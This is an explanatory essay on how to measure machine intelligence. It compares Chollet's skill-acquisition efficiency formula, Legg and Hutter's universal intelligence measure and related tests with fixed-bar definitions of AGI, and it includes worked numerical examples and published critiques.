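# Measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, and how this differs from defining AGI by a fixed bar

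## Skill, learning speed and fixed bars

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do about as wide a range of intellectual work as a human can. Researchers have no agreed test for it, partly because they mean different things by "intelligence".

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as a matter of degree. Roughly, a system is more intelligent the less experience it needs to gain a new skill. Other definitions set a fixed bar, and a system counts as AGI once it passes. The bar may be doing most economically valuable work, as in OpenAI's definition, or matching an educated adult across a list of abilities.

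A system can do well by one standard and badly by the other. One trained on most of the written record might do a great deal of paid work but still learn slowly. Another might learn as fast as a clever child but fall short of a fixed bar because it knows almost nothing when it is tested.

### Skill and the ability to gain it

Skill is how well a system performs a given task at a given moment. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was skilled enough to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A hypothetical beginner might learn the rules of chess, lose every game in the first week, and beat some of the stronger players at the local club a few months later. The beginner would have lost to Deep Blue at every stage, but could start learning bridge right away. Deep Blue's chess ability came from its engineers, who would have had to do more work before it could play bridge.

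According to Chollet, many researchers in the 1970s expected chess to require the whole of rational thought, and the AI pioneer Allen Newell listed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning among the things it involved. People do use these abilities to play chess, but a program can skip most of them by searching through possible moves. Building a chess champion therefore taught its builders little beyond how to build one.

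This is why the same evidence supports different conclusions about a person and a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, using abilities that are also useful for other tasks. Consistent with this, the review *Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports that chess players outscored non-players on overall cognitive ability by half a standard deviation, and that among players, chess skill correlated with broad abilities, including the ability to solve new problems. The review's evidence is against chess training causing any of this. A program's chess rating has no such correlation with broad abilities.

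Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill, without improving a system's ability to learn, by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data. His example of adding data is a lookup table that stores a huge number of game situations, each with a good move, and handles a new situation by finding the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, the table could play any video game well, but its ability to handle unfamiliar situations would never grow, because the rule for finding the nearest situation fixes that ability in advance.

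Skill is still the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal, as Chollet grants. A firm that wants its contracts translated has little reason to care how many contracts the system needed for training, and the effects of AI on employment depend on what systems can do, regardless of how they learned to do it. Much of the appeal of fixed bars comes from cases like these.

### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

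Psychologists debated this distinction a century ago. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, a 1921 symposium, Colvin took intelligence to be "the capacity to learn". He noted that existing tests mostly measured what people had already learned, such as vocabulary and arithmetic. He accepted them as indirect measures only if everyone taking a test had "a common opportunity to learn" its contents. Pupils in the same school come close to meeting this condition, but a person and a language model are far from it. Another contributor equated intellect with "the power of good responses", meaning responses that are true to the facts. This definition does not consider how anyone came to give those responses.

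In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided adult ability into fluid and crystallized ability. Fluid ability is a general capacity to perceive relations in any material, new or old. He thought it grew until adolescence and then slowly declined. Crystallized ability consists of habits of judgement in a particular field, which are first built up through fluid ability but no longer need it. In Cattell's view, an intelligence test measures a mixture of the two, with fluid ability dominating in children and crystallized ability determining peak performance in adults. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, concluded from the two men's letters that Cattell had adopted and renamed Donald Hebb's "intelligence A" and "intelligence B". Hebb had been testing patients after brain surgery, one of whom scored 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on language tests and below the mean on non-language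 ones.

Chollet maps crystallized intelligence onto skill and fluid intelligence onto the ability to acquire skill. These match only loosely, because Cattell's fluid ability is the ability to see relations, which ought to help with learning but isn't a rate of learning. It is also unclear whether people have a single general rate of learning.

- Among people learning the programming language Python, *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* found that the fastest moved through the lessons two and a half times as quickly as the slowest. The fast ones also wrote more accurate programs.
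- Chemistry students in *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* showed nearly the reverse pattern. Their initial knowledge varied widely, with the middle half starting between 54% and 69%, yet they improved at almost the same rate.
- *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* reports four experiments on learning movement sequences without deliberate effort. No participant was consistently better at it than the others, although the same people differed reliably in working memory.

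So "how fast does this person learn?" may have no answer until someone says what the person is learning.

### Learning curves, priors and experience

A learning curve plots skill against the amount of experience. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, trace the idea to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 reported how many repetitions a person needed to memorise increasingly long lists of meaningless syllables. Ebbinghaus tested recall of the syllables the person had studied, whereas a machine-learning curve shows performance on cases the learner has not seen.

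The formal version takes a training set $S_n$ of $n$ examples drawn at random. The learner $L$ turns it into a predictor $L(S_n)$, and $R$ stands for that predictor's expected error on new cases. The curve is the average error over all the training sets that chance might have supplied:

$$\bar{R}_n(L) = \mathbb{E}_{S_n}\left[R(L(S_n))\right]$$

For a task with right and wrong answers, skill is one minus this error. Sample efficiency is how few examples or interactions a learner needs to reach a stated level of skill. On the plot, this is the number of examples or interactions at which the curve first reaches that level.

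Sample efficiency ignores what the learner knew at the start. Skill-acquisition efficiency accounts for this by measuring how much new skill a system gains relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses. Priors are whatever a system knows, or has built in, before it meets the task. Experience is the information it takes in about the task while learning. *ARC-AGI Series*, from ARC Prize, which runs a set of puzzle benchmarks based on Chollet's ideas, adds that only novel and relevant information counts as experience. Neural networks often go through the same examples many times, and on this definition the later passes add little experience, though they take as much computing as the first. Many papers plot skill against the number of passes or training steps and call the result a learning curve, but Viering and Loog prefer "training curve" for these plots.

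Language models make it hard to separate priors from experience. Developers first pretrain a model on a large body of data, before it meets a particular task. The model can then learn from material in its current input without any change to its weights (the internal numbers that training sets), which is called in-context learning. Suppose someone invents a code and gives a pretrained model ten worked examples of it, and the model deciphers an eleventh message. If pretraining counts as a prior, the model learned the code from ten examples. If pretraining counts as experience, the model also drew on a large amount of earlier data, some of it probably about codes. The same difficulty arises with a human solver, who brings years of reading and puzzles to the ten examples.

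### Two learners whose curves cross

Even when priors and experience are settled, there may be no way to rank two learners. Suppose learner A reaches 60% after 10 examples and levels off at 70% by example 1,000, while learner B reaches only 30% after 10 examples but 95% after 1,000. Suppose also that neither ever gets worse with more data.

| Budget | Target | Learner A | Learner B | More efficient |
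|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | 60% | reaches it | is at 30% | A |
| 10 examples | 90% | is at 60% | is at 30% | neither gets there |
| 1,000 examples | 60% | needs at most 10 | needs more than 10 | A |
| 1,000 examples | 90% | never gets there | needs at most 1,000 | B |

A is the more efficient learner for a 60% target and B for a 90% target. Their learning curves cross somewhere between 10 and 1,000 examples, so which one learns more efficiently depends on the target and the number of examples allowed.

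Averaging skill over several training sizes, as the commonly used area under the learning curve does, doesn't solve this problem, because the ranking can depend on which sizes are chosen. Over 10 and 1,000 examples, A averages 65% and B 62.5%. Adding a third size, 2,000, where B still scores 95%, puts B ahead, 73.3% to 66.7%. Viering and Loog object that the measure treats every sample size as equally likely and that it can't distinguish learners whose curves cross.

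Priors can change the comparison even in the top row of the table. Suppose that before seeing any examples A already scored 50% and B scored 10%. If ten examples then raised A to 60% and B to 30%, B gained more from the same experience but still scored lower. B's 20-point gain may not, however, represent twice as much improvement in ability as A's 10-point gain. Woodrow (1938), in *The Relation Between Abilities and Improvement With Practice*, had 56 people practise seven tests for 39 days, and their average score at adding rows of numbers rose from 47.1 to 85.6. He warned that going from 90 to 95 might take a much larger or much smaller increase in ability than going from 40 to 45.

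Real learning curves often cross. In their review, Viering and Loog cite a comparison of two standard methods, logistic regression and decision trees, whose curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets. Logistic regression, the simpler method, did better on small samples, and decision trees did better on large ones. In another comparison, the curves of logistic regression and naive Bayes crossed on 7 of 15 datasets. These are modest statistical methods applied to tables of data. Viering and Loog also mention a claim that the curves of deep networks do not cross, which they treat as a possible exception that nobody yet understands.

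More data can also make a learner worse. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, built a database of learning curves from 265 datasets. They found that about 14% of the curves departed significantly from the expected shape, either getting worse at some point as data increased or failing to show steadily diminishing returns. The share was 1.5% for decision trees and 37.7% for linear discriminant analysis, an old statistical classifier. They also tested a popular shortcut for choosing a method, which tries every candidate on a little data, drops the worst and gives the rest more. Crossing curves made the choice harder, because the shortcut may drop a method in the first round that would have done best with more data.

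When accuracy can fall again after rising, it is also unclear what counts as reaching a target. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) uses the first checkpoint at or above the target, even if accuracy drops later. Runs that miss the target within the training budget have no recorded time, and the averages exclude them. A method that succeeds quickly once in ten runs could therefore have a better average time than one that succeeds every time at a moderate pace. The paper states that its summaries depend on the target, the training budget and the dataset sizes tested.

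### Bars on efficiency, degrees of breadth

It is tempting to pair degrees with learning and bars with skill. The pairing fails in both directions.

ARC Prize sets a threshold on efficiency, defining AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. If a person's learning curve crosses a machine's, the machine matches the person at one target and falls short at another, so applying the definition requires choosing a target and a budget. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) credits Chollet with defining AGI as a system capable of "efficiently acquiring new skills" and solving problems that nobody designed or trained it for. This definition treats efficiency as a yes-or-no property without saying how efficient a system must be. Chollet's 2019 paper was more guarded, calling general intelligence a spectrum and "not a binary property", though it also recommended picking a range of tasks and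 aiming for a well-defined threshold within it.

ARC Prize (2025) has used a second bar, under which AGI will have arrived when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. This bar does not take a system's experience into account. It also depends on how hard people look, since a year without new examples might mean that AI has improved or that people searched less.

Breadth of skill can be measured by degree rather than against a fixed bar. An evaluator could score a system from 0 to 10 on each of ten abilities, with 10 representing an educated adult, and add up the scores. A total of 58 would be informative whether or not anyone defined AGI as 100, but it wouldn't show how much experience the system needed to get there.

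## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) proposed a formula that produces a single score for breadth, covering every task that could be written as a computer program rather than just ten abilities. They started from psychologists' definitions of intelligence and summarized them in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

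### From a sentence to a formula

An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a program, a dog or a person pressing buttons. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with. They take turns, with the environment sending an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responding with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head is best. If they are heavily biased, an agent that tracks the results can find a better guess.

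The agent learns its task from rewards, much as a dog learns from treats. It gets no instructions because the test is meant for all machines, some of which may not understand language.

An agent's success in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there. For agent $\pi$ and environment $\mu$,

$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over everything that chance might do. An endless run could make the sum infinite, so Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.

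The next step is to combine the results from all environments. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. The results of a trillion coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list itself would reproduce them. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment of 10 bits counts about a thousand times as much as one of 20. Adding up the weighted successes over $E$, the set of all computable environments that respect the cap on reward, gives the agent's universal intelligence:

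$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that also fits the four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. Because simple environments get more weight, agents that expect simple patterns do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

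Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because chess carries a tiny weight and the machine can do nothing else. A crude program that tabulates which action has produced the best rewards after each observation would score higher. Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run exactly, scores highest. It considers every computable environment, weighs each by how simple it is and how well it fits events so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

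All these agents are scored on one scale, and nothing in the formula marks a point where general intelligence begins. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the score as a continuum so that it can describe AGI and superintelligence without an exact threshold for either. A bar set at the typical human score would be hard to place, because Legg and Hutter didn't know what that score would be. They thought it might not be high compared with the scores of some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses.

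### Learning speed as lost reward

The formula has no term for how fast an agent learns, so slow learning lowers an agent's score only through the reward it misses while learning. Legg and Hutter call a fast learner "data efficient" in this sense. They deliberately leave out computing resources, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

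How much the loss matters depends on how the evaluator adds up reward over time. Suppose a task pays 1 for each correct action and 0 otherwise. An agent called Fast earns nothing for 10 steps and then gets everything right. Another, Slow, earns nothing for 1,000 steps and then also gets everything right. They end up equally skilled. Their average rewards per step are:

| Length of trial | Fast | Slow | Gap |
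|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 steps | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.999 | 0.900 | 0.099 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 0.99999 | 0.999 | about 0.001 |

Slow needs a hundred times as much experience as Fast throughout, but the gap in their scores can be anything from 0 to 0.99.

Discounting has a similar effect. The usual method multiplies the reward at step $i$ by $\gamma^i$, where $\gamma$ is below 1, so that later rewards count for less. If a perfect run scores 1, an agent that starts earning rewards after $n$ steps scores $\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, Fast scores 0.90 and Slow scores almost nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, Fast scores 0.999 and Slow scores 0.905.

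The ranking of two agents can also depend on the length of the trial. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step and another that explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, before earning 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the totals are about 90 and 36. After 1,000 steps they are about 900 and 936, so this is another case of crossing learning curves.

Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition without a setting like $\gamma$ to choose. They achieved this by capping total reward, but each environment then has its own schedule of rewards. One of their sample environments gives a reward of $2^{-k}$ at step $k$ for alternating between two actions. If Fast and Slow faced that schedule, with the same delays before they began to collect reward, Fast would score about 0.001 and Slow practically nothing, because 99.9% of the reward would be gone by step 10. Hernández-Orallo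 and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, object to the cap for this reason. Environments that give much of their reward late generally need longer programs, so the measure favours agents that hurry.

### A version that computers can run

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because that would require finding the shortest program for each environment. Finding it means ruling out every shorter program, and no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever finish. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) calls this a major limitation and suggests restricting the set of environments or using a measure of simplicity that also accounts for running time.

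Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is not a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, though no finite set of checks could establish this, and they keep the definition while looking for better checks.

Legg and Veness (2011) built such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They avoided computing $K$ by generating random programs, bit by bit, in BF, a programming language with eight basic symbols. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being generated, so the sampling itself gives shorter programs more weight. Each program acts as an environment. Legg and Veness discarded any that took more than 1,000 computing steps to respond, and ran each remaining program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero. They also dropped discounting, which would have given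 the least weight to later steps, when an agent has probably learned the most.

Legg and Veness tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked as they had expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by an agent that only tracked each action's average reward, then three versions of a standard method called Q-learning. MC-AIXI, a workable approximation of AIXI, scored highest. Shorter trials lowered every learning agent's score, but only MC-AIXI fell in the ranking, because its more powerful model of the world took longer to learn. They tried to modify it to do as well in short trials, but failed.

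This is decent evidence that the measure ranks simple learning programs sensibly. It also confirms that trial length, which the evaluator chooses, can affect the ranking of real agents as well as invented ones.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. $K$ is defined using the language of a particular universal computer, one that can run any program, called the reference machine. Legg and Veness point out that a reference machine resembling the language Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one resembling Prolog would give more weight to environments with logical rules.

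Switching machines changes $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. This matters little for predicting sequences, because it adds only a limited number of errors. But a 20-bit change in $K$ multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a million, which is enough to change how agents rank. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

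Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that changing the reference machine can push AIXI's score close to the minimum. Suppose AIXI is built for one reference machine, and an environment gives no reward forever after AIXI's first action but full reward forever after any other first action. A new reference machine can put 99.9% of the weight on this environment and spread the remaining 0.1% as before. On the new machine, that AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. The same construction works for any two agents that would at some point respond differently to the same history, so one machine can rank the first agent higher and another can rank the second higher.

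Leike and Hutter also proved that any computable agent, including one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum for some choice of reference machine. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Experience may not correct a bad choice either. Leike and Hutter describe a version of AIXI that starts with a near-certain assumption that leaving a particular routine will end all future reward. As long as the routine's expected reward stays above some tiny amount, the agent never leaves it, so it never makes the observations that would show the assumption to be false.

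One reply is that nobody would choose such machines. Legg and Veness changed several details of their machine, such as the number of symbols on its tape, and got qualitatively similar results. But they had tried only one basic machine, which they called a single data point. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines should count as unnatural, but when they wrote, nobody had found a satisfactory test of naturalness. A test could require a short translation to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. For now, a ranking holds relative to a named machine, so a careful evaluator would repeat the test on several.

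A related objection is that much of the score comes from trivial tasks. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so simplest environments could carry about 95% of the weight. Many simple environments also give the same reward whatever the agent does. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet performance on the rest almost completely determines the score. The weight was less concentrated in Legg and Veness's sample, where programs of ten symbols or fewer made up almost 40%.

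### Knowledge the agent already has

The invented example can include a third agent, Primed, whose engineers have built in the solution. Primed earns the full reward from the first step, so it scores 1 in every row of the table and beats Fast without learning anything.

Leike and Hutter show that a lookup table containing AIXI's responses for the first $k$ steps scores almost as well as AIXI itself, if $k is large enough that later rewards hardly count. Legg and Hutter had already accepted this consequence. They say they don't care whether a high score comes from a clever algorithm or an enormous table, because either way the machine can solve a huge range of problems.

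That is a reasonable answer for someone who wants useful machines, but it fits less well with a remark earlier in their paper that handling a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence. The formula gives full credit for handling a problem immediately. Testing across many environments helps somewhat, since no engineer could prepare answers for all of them, but if a few simple environments have most of the weight, a fairly small table of prepared answers might score fairly well. The formula also does not penalize practice before the test, whereas Chollet's 2019 formula corrects for both priors and experience.

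### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that would work on a person, an ape or a program, even if the examiner didn't know in advance how able or fast the subject was. Their test adjusts the difficulty and the time allowed as it runs, and the examiner can stop it at any moment and get a score.

They first changed the environments. Rewards run from −1 to 1, an agent acting at random averages zero, and the subject's actions can always still affect its future reward. A computable measure of complexity replaces $K$, adding the logarithm of the environment's slowest response time to the length of its program. The test then repeats these steps:

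1. Pick an unused environment at the current level of complexity, starting from the lowest.
2. Let the subject act until its time runs out, starting with one microsecond, and record its average reward, $r$.
3. Multiply the level by $1 + r/2$. A subject at level 8 moves up to 10 after a reward of 0.5 and down to 6 after −0.5.
4. Increase the time allowed by half, whatever the result.

The final score is the average of $r$ over all the environments. Difficulty affects this average only indirectly. A subject that earns 0.2 in each of 40 rounds raises its level about 45-fold, while one that earns 0.1 raises it only sevenfold, so keeping a high average requires handling much harder environments. A subject gains nothing by failing on purpose to get easier tasks, because the level falls only in proportion to the reward lost. The ban on repeats stops the subject from memorising an environment it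 has already met.

Speed matters a great deal in this version. The time allowed per round starts at one microsecond and takes 35 rounds to pass one second. A person would score zero in nearly all of those rounds, and the zeros count toward the score. About six minutes into the test, when a round lasts two minutes, zeros still make up three-quarters of the person's results.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore offer a second version that counts steps instead of seconds, starting with one step and increasing the limit by half each round. A subject that does badly on the timed version but well on the step-based one is intelligent but slow. Counting steps also brings the test closer to measuring sample efficiency, since the subject has only a limited number of interactions in which to work out each environment. The test still doesn't account for what the subject knew beforehand.

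The 2010 paper gave only illustrative results. According to Legg and Veness, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues then gave a simpler interactive test to people and to a basic Q-learning program. The test used environments with three, six or nine states and random connections between them. The people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect that such simple random patterns suit algorithms better than humans.

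## Chollet's formula for skill-acquisition efficiency

Under Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent with the answers built in scores at least as well as one that has to work them out. François Chollet, then at Google, designed his 2019 formula to reverse this. A system scores lower the more it already knows about a task and the more information it needs while learning.

### Two ways to buy skill

Suppose an engineer works out how to solve one type of IQ question and writes the method down as a program. The program then answers every question of that type, but the engineer did the thinking. Chollet considers such a program no more intelligent than the ink and paper that record a mathematical proof. Unlike the engineer, the program could not go on to solve other kinds of problem.

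Training data can give a program skill at a task, much as an engineer can by programming it in. OpenAI Five, a system for playing the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. The blog post *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* points out that professional players spend less than ten years learning Dota. Within days of OpenAI opening the system to the public, players below champion level found strategies that reliably beat it. The system also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters.

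A high score therefore doesn't show how much of a system's skill its developers produced in one of these ways. In 2019 Chollet believed that deep learning systems could handle only situations close to their training data, though he accepted that later methods might do better. The argument doesn't depend on this belief. Even if a network generalizes widely, its score on a familiar task is poor evidence of that ability, because the lookup table described earlier could get the same score.

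### Why the scale is human

Legg and Hutter wanted one scale for every possible agent, but Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence needs a particular range of tasks. He starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that any two optimization methods have the same average performance over all possible problems if every problem counts equally, so one method can beat another only on a narrower range of problems. This doesn't refute Legg and Hutter, because they give simple environments more weight, but it does mean somebody has to choose the weights.

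His other evidence is that human thinking is specialized. People quickly find a nearly shortest route through a few points on a map, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and more or less helpless in four. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. Someone who runs well probably also swims and throws better than average, so it makes sense to call them fit, even though no human body is suited to the surface of Venus.

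Chollet concludes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary". He argues that human tasks are the only range that researchers can currently assess meaningfully, though he doesn't deny that very different intelligences could exist or have value.

A human scale also needs a human starting point. Chollet takes his from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what people know innately:

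- Objects hold together, continue to exist and affect each other only by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

Chollet thinks a test that is fair to people and machines should assume only this knowledge. Such a test can't use language or even arrows, because people have to learn what they mean. He would not correct for innate learning strategies, because these are the intelligence the test is meant to measure. But he admits that the boundary between knowledge and learning strategies is partly subjective. For example, the brain's navigation system could count as knowledge of the world or as a strategy for learning about it.

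### The learner, its product and the task

In Chollet's terms, software that learns to filter spam is an intelligent system, and the filter it writes is a skill program. The task is whatever supplies the emails and scores the filter's decisions. A task can also have a state that changes, such as the board position in chess.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. The task produces an email.
2. The learner writes a filter without having seen that email.
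3. The filter decides whether the email is spam.
4. The task scores the decision and sends feedback.
5. The learner updates itself.

The sequence of emails, decisions and feedback is a curriculum. When training stops, the learner writes a final filter, which handles new emails without the learner's help. The filter's skill is its average total score across all possible test runs, which vary by chance. The formula therefore treats skill as a property of the filter and intelligence as a property of the learner.

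This final stage differs from a school exam. A child can still learn during an exam, so Chollet would treat it as further training, but without feedback. The same would apply to a language model that adapts to a puzzle while solving it.

Before measuring anything, the evaluator sets a sufficient level of skill for each task $T$, $\theta_T$, such as 90% of emails sorted correctly, and a value, $\omega_T$, for reaching it. A system's scope is the set of tasks that have some value and that it can learn to the required level with a suitable curriculum.

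### Difficulty, priors and experience

The remaining terms again use Kolmogorov complexity, which Chollet writes as $H$ instead of $K$. He also uses a relative version, $H(a \mid b)$, the length of the shortest program that produces $a$ when given $b$ as input. For example, producing this year's phone book from scratch takes a long program, but a program given last year's edition can be much shorter because it only has to change a few entries.

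**Generalization difficulty** compares two filters. $Sol$ is the shortest filter that reaches the required skill in the final test, and $TrainSol$ is the shortest one that performs as well as possible on the training emails. For a curriculum $C$,

$$GD_{T,C} = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol)}{H(Sol)}$$

Suppose $Sol$ takes 1,000 bits to write, and turning $TrainSol$ into $Sol$ takes 600 bits. The difficulty is then 0.6. If $TrainSol$ were already good enough for the final test, the difficulty would be zero. (One sentence in the paper describes this term as the share of the solution that the training solution explains, but the formula gives the share that it leaves unexplained.)

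Chollet treats the simplest rule that fits the training data as something that needs correcting, because it discards any information that wasn't needed to fit that data. In his example, a learner is given two points, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". A very short rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

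The main formula uses a version of difficulty that also takes account of the learner's starting state, $IS_0$:

$$GD_{IS,T,C} = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol, IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

Chollet calls this measure of difficulty developer-aware because it accounts for how the developers may have prepared the system for the task. If the spam software comes with a list of common scam phrases that saves 100 of the 600 bits, the difficulty falls to 0.5.

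**Priors** are the share of the solution that the starting state already supplies:

$$P_{IS,T} = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol \mid IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

If the phrase list cuts the 1,000 bits to 900, the software's priors are 0.1. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, so adding an encyclopedia of birds would barely change this figure. But anything in the starting state that shortens the description of the solution counts as priors, including the innate learning strategies that Chollet says a test should not correct for.

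**Experience** adds up the useful information that the curriculum offers at each step, $t$:

$$E_{IS,T,C} = \frac{1}{H(Sol)} \sum_t \left[ H(Sol \mid IS_t) - H(Sol \mid IS_t, data_t) \right]$$

The expression in brackets measures how much the new data could shorten the rest of the solution, given what the learner knows at that point. Suppose a lesson contains 60 useful bits. A quick learner absorbs them all the first time, so repeating the lesson adds nothing and its total experience is 60 bits. A slower learner absorbs only 20 bits each time, so the lesson contains 60 bits it hasn't yet learned the first time, 40 the second and 20 the third, for a total of 120. Two learners can therefore get different amounts of experience from identical lessons.

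This is also why the measure differs from sample efficiency. By this measure, a learner that reads a million uninformative emails has no more experience than one that skips them.

### The formula and the threshold inside it

With $p(C)$ as the probability of each curriculum, the intelligence of a system over a scope is

$$I = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C \in Cur_T^{\theta_T}} p(C)\, \frac{GD_{IS,T,C}}{P_{IS,T} + E_{IS,T,C}} \right]$$

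The fraction divides the difficulty of the task by all the relevant information the system had, whether built in or learned. The sum covers only $Cur_T^{\theta_T}$, the curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, and weights each by its probability. If these curricula have a total probability of 60% and the fraction is 1.25 for each, the sum is 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75. Better teaching makes success more likely, so the score partly reflects the teacher. The formula then multiplies the sum by the task's value and the required skill, and averages the results over the tasks in the scope.

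The sufficient-skill version of the formula measures how efficiently a system reaches a threshold $\theta_T$, which is a level of skill on one task and not a bar for counting as AGI. If the threshold is 90%, a filter that gets 99% right receives no more credit for skill than one that gets 90%, and a learner that always stops at 89% receives none.

Chollet's other version, for optimal skill, replaces $\theta_T$ with the highest skill the system can reach and includes only the curricula that bring it to that level. Difficulty, priors and experience are then all defined relative to this new target, which may be higher or lower than $\theta_T$. A system that can never get past 70% might do well in this version because its target is easier to reach.

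Chollet generally prefers the version of the formula for sufficient skill, because people who use these systems usually want adequate performance at low cost. He also says that efficiency "cannot be meaningfully compared between systems that arrive at vastly different levels of skills", so the evaluator should fix a level that every system can reach. When two systems' learning curves cross, fixing a level determines which system is more efficient, but only at that level.

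The systems also need to share the same scope of tasks. Because the formula takes an average, a system that learns one task very efficiently could otherwise score higher than one that learns the same task and a hundred harder ones.

### A worked example

Suppose two systems, Veteran and Novice, reach the same level of skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.5. Veteran starts with most of the solution and needs little experience, while Novice starts with very little of it and needs more. The task's value and the required skill are the same for both, so only the fraction in the formula matters when comparing them.

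| System | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.9 | 0.56 |
| Novice | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 1.25 |

Novice scores 2.25 times as high as Veteran, even though it needed three times as much experience. Anyone who compared only the amount of training would pick Veteran as the better learner. By this measure, Veteran needed little training mainly because its developers had already built in much of the knowledge it needed.

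Novice can produce a complete solution even though its total is only 0.4, because the shares all refer to the shortest adequate program and a system may reach the same skill with a different program.

Giving both systems a difficulty of 0.5 is a simplification. Veteran's starting state supplies 80% of the solution, and the training solution can only reduce the remaining 20%. Its developer-aware difficulty is therefore at most 0.2, and its score at most 0.2 / 0.9, or 0.22. Novice then scores more than five times as high. Priors lower a system's score in two ways, by raising the denominator and by limiting the numerator. A system with the whole solution built in has priors of 1 and a difficulty of 0, so it scores 0.

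This affects how the formula treats pretraining. Suppose Veteran is a language model whose priors before pretraining were 0.1, and pretraining supplied the other 0.7. If an evaluator counts pretraining as experience, the bottom of the fraction is still 0.9, assuming the model absorbed everything the first time. But the starting state is now the untrained model, so the difficulty could be 0.5. The same model could score 0.56 if pretraining counts as experience, but at most 0.22 if it counts as priors.

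Chollet thinks it would generally be impractical to measure priors in full. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on the same tasks and at the same level of skill. The most intelligent system is then the one that needs the least experience to reach that level. This comparison doesn't require calculating the fraction in the formula.

### Calculating the terms

*Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* calls generalization difficulty "completely uncalculateable". The quantity depends on shortest programs, which no general procedure can find. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) notes that no computable function approximates the algorithmic complexity $H$ to within a fixed distance. He also observes that Chollet proves no theorems with his definitions.

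Gurevich's most serious objection is to the ratios. Changing the programming language can add a constant to $H$, and adding the same constant to the numerator and denominator of a fraction can change its value a lot. In his example, a difficulty of 1/100 becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, in a language that adds a million bits to every program.

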